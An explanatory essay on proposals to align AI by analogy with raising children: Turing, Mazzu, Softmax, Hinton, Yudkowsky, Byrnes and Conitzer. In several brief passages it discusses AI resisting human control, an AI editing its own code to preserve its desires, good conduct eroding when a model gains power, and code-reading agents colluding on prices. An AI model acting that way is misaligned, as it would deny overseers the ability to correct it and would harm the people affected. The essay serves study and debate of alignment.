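Psychologists largely agree on how toddlers behave but disagree about why. Michael Tomasello and his colleagues hold that people evolved to depend on one another for food and therefore have a natural concern for others, which upbringing builds on. The strongest evidence for this is that toddlers in several countries help strangers without a reward. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality Theory* (2023) disputes this account because chimpanzees in similar tests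 also help without a reward, sometimes at a slight disadvantage to themselves, so helping can't be what distinguishes humans. The paper adds that most of the children studied came from Western, educated and rich societies, and argues that young children are largely selfish until exposure to local norms changes them.

The two sides are partly looking at different behaviour. Early helping requires children to give up almost nothing, while early selfishness shows up mostly when they must give away food or toys, so the same 2-year-old can be both helpful and selfish. Researchers still disagree about whether early helping develops into a willingness to make sacrifices for others or whether children learn that separately. Only studies that follow the same children for years could settle the question.

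The role of experience is clearest over short periods, because researchers can randomly choose which children meet a reliable adult but not which children have responsive parents. *Variability in social reasoning* considers whether attachment security, a child's confidence that a caregiver will respond when needed, helps to explain why some infants expect others to be helpful and some don't. A link would be hard to interpret, because responsive parents also pass on their genes and often their circumstances, and an easygoing baby may make its parents more responsive.

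Researchers agree that children learn the content of local norms, but disagree about how they learn it. According to *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2023), many researchers believe that natural selection gave people mental processes specifically for acquiring norms and a motive to follow them. The paper proposes instead that children are born with general-purpose learning abilities and build their explicit understanding of rules by talking and interacting with other people. On that view, the readiness to follow norms that House and colleagues found in eight societies would also be something each society teaches. This readiness appears at similar ages everywhere, which fits an inherited schedule, but the same pattern would appear if adults everywhere begin to expect more of children at about age six.

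## Should AI agents be raised like children?

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed building a machine with the mind of a child and educating it, which he thought would be easier than programming an adult mind. His paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* compares a child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets. A teacher would educate the machine partly through rewards and punishments. Rewards would make it more likely to repeat what it had just done, and punishments less likely, which is very nearly reinforcement learning. Turing saw that this would be slow, because the number of rewards and punishments limits how much a pupil can learn from them, so he also wanted the teacher to give instructions in a symbolic language. He had taught one such machine a few things, but he considered his methods too unorthodox for the experiment to count as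 a success.

Turing wanted his child machine to become intelligent. More recent proposals borrow from childhood, or from parenthood, to make machines trustworthy.

### What the proposals would have developers do

The psychologist Gopnik argues in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI’s Deepest Dilemmas* that people who want a robot's goals to match human goals should study caregivers, including parents, grandparents, babysitters and preschool teachers. Caregivers regularly raise helpless children to be adults whom others can live with. But those adults also choose their own goals, so caregiving is an odd model for a developer who wants obedience. The philosopher Regina Rini accepted that consequence in *Raising good robots*, a 2017 essay for the magazine Aeon. She would start robots off with a recognisably human morality and reason with them when they depart from it, much as parents do with teenagers.

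Mazzu (2024) makes a more detailed proposal in *Supertrust foundational alignment*. Language models learn from text full of human plans to control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Mazzu argues that models therefore learn to represent people as a threat during pre-training, their first and longest stage of training on text, and that later training can't be relied on to correct this. Mazzu proposes that developers instead build in a picture of humanity as the parent of AI, with the two trusting each other as a family does. People would still control the AI, but would sincerely intend to lift the controls once it had proved trustworthy. The model would follow a curriculum that starts with evolution, survival and family and moves on to ethical judgement, while developers strengthened the internal activity associated with those concepts. Related proposals are based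 on autonomy-supporting parenting, in which parents explain their rules and hand over decisions as the child becomes able to make them.

Mazzu's only evidence comes from asking GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 the same three linked questions 1,000 times each. The questions were how people will most likely act towards a future superintelligence, how it would respond to that if it had instincts, and what it would then do. The most frequent answers were that people would try to control it, that it would respond with something like distrust or fear, and that it would resist. This is weak evidence, because each question leads the model towards the next answer, and a model that had merely been trained on a lot of science fiction would answer the same way. The answers are also predictions about a fictional machine, so they don't show that the models themselves distrust people. Mazzu says that the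 argument doesn't depend on these answers, but without them it has no experimental support, since he did not train a model on the proposed curriculum.

The company Softmax wants agents to learn cooperation by living together. Softmax's *Align to flourish* defines "organic alignment" as individuals who depend on one another coming to share the goal of their group's flourishing. Its main example is the body, where liver cells and muscle cells do different work but serve the same organism. Softmax trains agents by multi-agent reinforcement learning in simple game-like worlds, starting with small groups. Groups that become well enough aligned to act as a single larger agent will then learn to align with one another, and so on up to a scale where the agents can join with people. Softmax contrasts this with control by rules or by a person in charge, which it thinks works best while an AI is weak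 and fails as the AI becomes smarter than whoever is in charge.

One problem with comparing agents to the cells of a body is that the cells descend from one fertilised egg and share nearly all their genes, so a liver cell that serves the body also serves copies of its own genes. Agents in a game have no such common interest unless their rewards supply it, and agents trained on a shared reward are easy for outsiders to exploit. Another problem is that people would join last, after the agents had spent a long time learning to serve groups that contained no people. A group can flourish at the expense of outsiders, as the pricing algorithms do. The mission statement reports no results showing how Softmax deals with either problem. *Origins of Trust*, an October 2026 essay by David Bloomin and Emmett Shear in Softmax's *Essays and research*, starts from the claim that every plan for aligning AI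 ends with systems that people trust. It distinguishes two theories of where that trust comes from.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has suggested making AI the parent rather than the child. At a conference in August 2025, he proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts, because a mother with her baby is the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. He admitted that he didn't know how to do this technically. The essay *What can we learn from parent-child alignment for AI* likewise describes parental care as evolution's solution to one special case of alignment, but one that often fails, since many parents neglect or abuse their children. Even devoted parents mostly favour their own children over other people's. An AI that served the public would have to care about billions of people whose interests conflict, and a mother's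 instinct offers little guidance on how to do that.

Sydney Levine and Michael Muthukrishna look to whole societies instead of families. Levine ran the experiments in which children and adults judged fishing hooks by asking what would happen if everyone used them, and Muthukrishna studies how cultures evolve. Their project, described on the Centre for Human Progress page *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026), will measure how reliably current agents reason about rules and agreements, then test in lifelike simulations which human mechanisms help populations of agents cooperate. The page cites a 2026 finding by Tennant and colleagues that four leading models changed up to 22% of their moral judgements when the same considerations came in a different order.

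Human societies don't offer a single pattern to copy. In a study of 15 populations that the Centre cites, people from larger communities were more willing to pay to punish unfair offers. Punishment can also uphold harmful customs, so Levine and Muthukrishna plan to judge the norms that agents settle on by explicit standards of fairness, such as whether everyone affected could agree to those norms.

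| Proposal | What developers would do | Experiments behind it |
|---|---|---|
| **Turing** | Build a simple learner and teach it | One informal attempt |
| **Gopnik; Rini** | Learn from caregivers; reason with the machine | None |
| **Mazzu** | Build family trust into pre-training and make controls temporary | Answers from three older models, no training |
| **Softmax** | Train agents in groups of growing size | Simulations, without reported results |
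| **Hinton** | Give AI a drive to care for people | None |
| **Levine and Muthukrishna** | Test norms and institutions on populations of agents | Planned |

### The detached lever

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, objected in 2008 to the idea of making an AI kind by raising it in a kind family. He compared it to a scene from an old science fiction show, in which the heroes board an alien ship that can pass through asteroids, find the lever that switches this power on, and carry the lever home to use in their own ship. The lever did nothing by itself on the alien ship, because the work was done by machinery out of sight. Yudkowsky thinks that a loving upbringing is a lever of this sort. His objection, the detached lever fallacy, can be set out in four steps:

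1. Kind treatment helps to make children kind because they have inherited a tendency to respond to it in that way.
2. A learner without that tendency may respond to the same treatment quite differently.
3. An AI has the human response only if its design or its training has produced it.
4. Treating an AI kindly relies on the response without producing it.

It follows that kind treatment alone gives no assurance of a kind AI.

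Suppose that in the donation game a "parent" always helps, and the learner trains on its own payoff. The learner earns 2 per round by helping in return and 3 by refusing, so it learns to refuse. A parent that plays tit-for-tat can teach it to help when d is 0.9, but only while the parent can respond. A learner whose reward is its own payoff plus half of the parent's learns to help either parent, and it has reason to continue when the parent can no longer respond. The parents behaved the same way towards both learners, so the difference came entirely from the reward.

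Yudkowsky also argues that a conditional response takes more machinery than an unconditional one. An animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs the machinery for growing the coat, plus a way to sense the cold and trigger the growth. By the same reasoning, an AI that becomes kind if people raise it kindly should be harder to design than one that is simply kind. This argument is less convincing for a system that learns in a general way. The small networks of Weis and colleagues learned to help conditionally by playing against varied partners, without anyone writing that rule into them. But playing with varied partners had this effect because conditional help raised the networks' payoffs, so the example still supports the broader objection.

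The claim that children inherit these tendencies is fairly safe, but psychologists disagree about how specific the tendencies are. If general learning abilities are enough to learn norms, an AI might need to share less of human nature than Yudkowsky supposes. It would still need something that makes it care about people's company and approval, as nearly every child does.

In the dialogue *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, Scott Alexander asks whether evolution has prepared people to draw moral lessons from reward and punishment, whereas other learners would draw only superficial ones. A child punished for stealing might conclude that stealing is wrong, while a machine might conclude only that it should avoid getting caught. Yudkowsky agrees that this would go wrong, but says several other things would go wrong at the same time, so getting even three of them to work as they do in children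 would not be enough. Alexander then asks what seems a more useful question, whether researchers could find out which features of a mind and its training data lead it to adopt a value instead of merely complying. Experiments would be needed to answer this, and they might show that an upbringing is one factor.

### Instincts first, then a childhood

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, accepts the objection but still thinks human nature is a promising model. In his book-length *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, he argues that the brain has something like the reward function of reinforcement learning, centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem. This function makes pain bad, and makes food good when a person is hungry. Byrnes traces all human desires to it, directly or indirectly, including the desire for compassion and justice.

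In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, Byrnes proposes that an AI would care about others if it had both suitable social instincts and suitable experience. He notes that people have tried raising wolves and chimpanzees from birth with love and firm boundaries, and that these attempts often end in serious injuries. The human-raised chimpanzees that fetched objects for their caretaker show that such animals can learn or retain some helpfulness, but few people would trust an adult chimpanzee with much power. Researchers would first have to work out how the circuits behind human social instincts operate, then build a version of them into the AI, possibly leaving some out. Byrnes thinks the circuits for compassion and for enjoying another's misfortune are separable, so a designer could strengthen one and weaken the other, though probably with side effects.

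In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes argues for trying this because people are the only available example of minds that sometimes act well without anyone controlling them. If people can bring about a good future, he reasons, then sufficiently human-like AIs probably can too. This argument depends on how human-like the AIs are. Byrnes expects that researchers will only partly understand the circuits, and that the resulting AI will fall outside the human range in its experience and perhaps its intelligence. Researchers then couldn't predict its behavior just from how people behave. They would need a detailed theory of how instincts and experience combine to form moral intuitions, which doesn't exist yet. Competition could also push developers to replace generous AIs with more selfish ones.

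Once an AI has the instincts, its childhood might matter less than the proposals suppose. Byrnes has in mind an AI that keeps learning throughout its life. It would drift towards whatever its reward function favours in the real world, much as grown children who spend years in a distant city settle into habits that suit them there, even if their parents shaped their behaviour at home.

Byrnes treats this only as a starting point. People raised in different cultures do keep different ideas of a good life, and children who grew up in Romania's worst orphanages suffered lasting harm. An AI might also do something irreversible, or alter its own code to preserve its early desires, before later experience could change them. He guesses that raising an AI in a loving family would probably work if it already had the right instincts, though he doubts a family would be necessary.

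### Have language models already had an upbringing?

Yudkowsky wrote his objection when most of an AI's knowledge of people came from what programmers typed in. Language models have since learned from a vast amount of human writing, and they may have picked up some of the instincts behind it. When Claude Opus 4.6 played something close to tit-for-tat, it responded to its partner much as a sensible person might, although nobody had programmed human instincts into it.

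This is a good reply to the claim that an AI would respond to people in a wholly alien way, but it gives less reason to expect kindness. People also respond to abuse with resentment, and they sometimes rebel against parents who control them too closely. A model that has learned those patterns could reproduce them, which is the part of Mazzu's worry that makes sense. Human writing includes both grateful and vengeful children, and which of them a model imitates probably depends on the role it infers it is playing.

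It is also unclear how long imitated decency lasts once training starts to reward results. In Shapira's interview *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly* (2026), Byrnes expects later AI to be much less friendly than today's Claude appears, and speaks of "ruthless sociopath" AI. He works mostly on reinforcement learning, which he expects and fears will become more important. In his account, human decency persists because the brain's reward function keeps supporting it. A language model's decency comes from imitating people, and nothing equivalent supports it when further training rewards something else. An AI's conduct will therefore imitate people less as more of its ability comes from rewarded results.

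The experiments by Piche and colleagues support Byrnes only in part, since small models became greedy when trained on their own scores but mostly not when trained with Advantage Alignment. So more reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily make an AI ruthless. The result depends on what the training rewards and who the AI's partners are. Byrnes would presumably agree, since he is looking for better reward functions himself. The disagreement is over whether anyone can find one that still works when the AI is far more capable than its teachers and faces new situations.

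### How far the comparison holds

Children depend on their caregivers for years and care about being comforted and approved of. In the donation game's terms, the caregiver's help brings a large benefit, and the child has long experience of how the caregiver responds. An AI also depends on its developers, who supply its computers and can alter or delete it. But this dependence gives the AI no reason to please them unless its training makes it care about continuing to exist or about their approval. Softmax makes mutual dependence the basis of alignment, which raises the question of what happens if the agents later find they can manage without people.

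Unlike parents, developers can start with a hundred identical copies of an AI agent, train each one differently, and keep those that turn out well. They can also return to an earlier version when training goes badly. They could therefore learn about moral education from controlled experiments that would be impossible or unethical with children. A badly raised person does limited harm, and people who were raised differently can often contain it, but every copy of a badly trained model has the same flaws, and a developer may run a million copies before anyone notices.

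Children and AI agents also need very different amounts of experience. In the marshmallow studies, two broken promises changed how long a child waited. The simple learners of Barfuss and Meylahn needed up to a million rounds to learn to cooperate. A person playing one round a minute for eight hours a day would take nearly six years to provide that many. The partners in this kind of training therefore have to be other programs, so a loving human family would be impractical as well as insufficient. Language models adapt within a few rounds, but only after training on more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes.

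Children start out much weaker than their parents and end up roughly equal to them, among millions of other adults who can object, refuse to deal with them or call the police. An AI could become more powerful than everyone who raised it. Mazzu points to grown children who care for their ageing parents as evidence that the stronger side can treat the weaker well. Many do, but they formed their attachments while they were dependent, and they still live among neighbours and under laws. Experiments that gave one language model the power of a "king" over shared resources suggest that good conduct among equals may not last once one of them gains power over the others. Hinton's version does address this problem, because a mother's care doesn't depend on what the baby can do in return.

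Models resemble children more closely in memory than one might expect. The essay *Models can’t remember their training. Neither can you* observes that parents shape a character that the child carries into adulthood, and that a model carries its weights into every conversation without being able to recall how it got them. Most adults also remember almost nothing of their first three years. But a growing child comes to remember particular people, and much of its trust is in them. A model with fixed weights doesn't remember earlier conversations, even with its trainers, unless somebody gives it a record of them. Whoever keeps that record can edit it, so the model might have less reason than a child to rely on what it seems to remember.

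Children and AI agents differ most deeply in how their rewards are set. Evolution shaped a person's innate reward function over many generations, whereas a developer chooses an agent's. This comparison makes more sense than Mazzu's, which likens pre-training to nature and later training to nurture, because both stages adjust the same weights and the text used in pre-training is already a product of human culture. A parent can offer praise or a sweet, but the child's brain determines how rewarding they are, while a developer sets that value directly. This helps to explain why the toddlers who received toy cubes for helping are a poor guide to training. The cubes competed with the toddlers' existing willingness to help, whereas an untrained agent has no such willingness for the reward to undermine. Developers also have to get the reward function itself right, which parents never have to think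 about.

### Which lessons can developers try?

Some advice about raising children makes sense for training AI agents, even if the agents are nothing like children. This applies to advice that describes the learner's surroundings, which a developer can reproduce, but not to advice that depends on how a child reacts to them.

| Idea from childhood | As training design | Evidence with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
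| **Meeting many kinds of people** | Vary the partners and hide who they are | Small networks learned to reciprocate |
| **Dependable adults** | Include partners that reliably return help | Simple learners learned to cooperate with tit-for-tat |
| **Good examples** | Let agents watch skilled or considerate conduct | Agents copied routes; Mistral's cooperation carried over to new games |
| **Explained rules** | Train on the reasons for a rule along with the rule | Suggestive at most |

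An agent should train with unreliable partners as well as dependable ones. A child who has met only reliable adults has no reason to check a stranger's promises, and an agent that has received only honest offers can't learn what a dishonest one looks like. To teach an agent whom to trust, a developer would mix reliable and unreliable partners, give the agent some evidence of which is which, and let the unreliable ones sometimes become reliable. The preschool experiments with accurate and inaccurate speakers would adapt easily to agents. An agent could watch two advisers make claims it can check, then decide whose advice to follow when it can't check.

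For good examples to teach an agent more than skill, it has to watch a partner give something up, as the generous adult did with the tokens in Rushton's experiment. Rushton's two-month follow-up is also worth copying. A developer could test the agent again much later, in a different game.

Explaining rules to agents has the strongest theoretical case but the least evidence. The agents of Köster and colleagues couldn't tell a pointless rule from a useful one, but an agent that had learned a rule's purpose might at least recognise when the rule no longer serves it. The closest test so far, Mistral's training on long-term reasoning, didn't establish whether the model learned the reasons or just the habit. Asking "what if everybody did that?" might suit copied agents especially well, because a developer can fill a simulated lake with copies of one agent and let it learn from what happens, while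 a child can only imagine the result. However, copies that learn to spare the fish for one another's sake have no reason to spare them for people who also fish there.

Other parenting advice assumes that the learner is a child. Affection does nothing for a learner that doesn't need it, and no experiment described here gives an agent such a need and then tests what affection does. Letting children break rules to find the limits makes sense because they do this anyway, but Yudkowsky remarks that it would be foolish to build an AI that misbehaves as a test when it could just ask. Patience with a selfish two-year-old is reasonable because most children grow more considerate. Developers have no comparable record for AI agents, and in many of the experiments with selfish learners, more training made matters worse. Gradually relaxing controls, as Mazzu recommends, may be sensible with a machine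 too, but the decision would have to be based on evidence of how that machine behaves, since the passage of time doesn't show that it has matured.

### Cooperating in ways that people can't

All these proposals assume that AI should come to cooperate somewhat as people do. Conitzer questions this in *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*. People often fail to cooperate, he argues, with international agreements as his main example, and good values don't remove the problem. Even agents with almost the same goals can end up with a result that both dislike, as happened with the two agents that kept lowering the quality of their joint service. Conitzer leaves open whether giving AI human-like social inclinations would be a real solution or wishful thinking. He is more interested in what software can do and people can't: show its code to a partner, run as several copies, and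 forget on purpose.

Suppose A and B play a single round of the donation game, and each is a program that can read the other's code. A helps if B's code is identical to its own and refuses otherwise. If B has the same code, both help and get 2. If B changes its code to take advantage of A, A refuses and B gets at most 0. Neither can gain by changing, so two selfish agents cooperate with no second round and no reputation at stake. Conitzer credits this idea to Moshe Tennenholtz, who published it in 2004. But the programs must match exactly, so a single harmless difference ends the cooperation.

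Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more robust version in 2018. A helps with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates what B's program would do against A's and does the same. Two such programs always help each other, because each chain of simulations eventually reaches a program that helps without simulating the other. If ε is 0.1, this takes ten steps on average, and A helps a program that never helps only one time in ten. B's help raises the chance of A's help by 1 − ε, which plays the same role in a single round as r does in the repeated game. B therefore gains by helping whenever 3 × (1 − ε) is greater than 1, which is true for any ε below two thirds.

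Agents can also commit themselves in steps. Agent A starts with a binding promise to help with 40% probability, whatever else happens. If B promises nothing in return and A goes no further, B can expect at most 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, which is less than the 2 it would get from full cooperation. So B promises 40% as well, A promises 40% of what remains, and the two continue in turn. Neither ever does better by stopping. Conitzer and Yuan Deng proved that step-by-step commitments like these can always lead to cooperation. People do something similar when they disarm in stages, but they can't make promises that are physically impossible to break.

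An agent may also play against a copy of itself. Suppose the copy makes the same choice as A with probability p. If A treats its own choice as evidence of what the copy will do, it expects 3p − 1 from helping and 3 − 3p from refusing, so it should help when p is above two thirds. This reasoning is called evidential decision theory. Causal decision theory counts only the effects of A's choice, so it recommends refusing, because A's choice doesn't cause the copy's. Philosophers have debated such cases for decades, mostly as thought experiments, but for software that runs in many copies, the theory it follows affects how it will behave.

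An agent that forgets can face a cooperation problem with itself. In one of Conitzer's examples, a person shut in for two identical days cares only about the current day and can't remember which day it is. Eating a cookie brings a benefit of 1 that day and a harm of 3 the next. Refusing it therefore gives up 1 to spare the next day's self 3, the same numbers as in the donation game. Someone who eats on both days gains 1 on the first and loses 2 on the second, an average loss of 0.5, while someone who abstains on both loses nothing. A person who treats today's choice as evidence about the other day's choice will abstain. A designer could put software in this position by choosing what it remembers, though Conitzer also shows that reasoning with missing memories leads to paradoxes in other cases.

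Designers can also encourage cooperation by changing who holds power over whom. Suppose A and B work on two projects. In one, A's help is worth 3 to B but B's is worth only 1 to A, and in the other the values are reversed. With d at 0.9, agents that treat the projects separately would each refuse to help in the one where they are stronger, because they would get back only 0.9 for every 1 they give up. If both agents instead respond to a refusal in either project by withholding help in both, each gives up 2 per round and can expect 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 in return, so both help. Conitzer and Catherine Moon studied this with committees and found that two members who wouldn't cooperate if one of them chaired both committees may cooperate if each chairs one. Companies that give one AI agent authority over another in every task lose this option.

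None of these methods requires raising an agent like a child or making it care about its partner. But they do require conditions that rarely hold between companies. Few companies would reveal their code to a competitor, and reading a neural network's weights doesn't show what it will do, so in practice an agent would be best at recognising exact copies of itself. The methods would also make collusion easier. Two pricing programs that could read each other's code could keep prices high from the first day, without the price wars that investigators now look for as signs of punishment.
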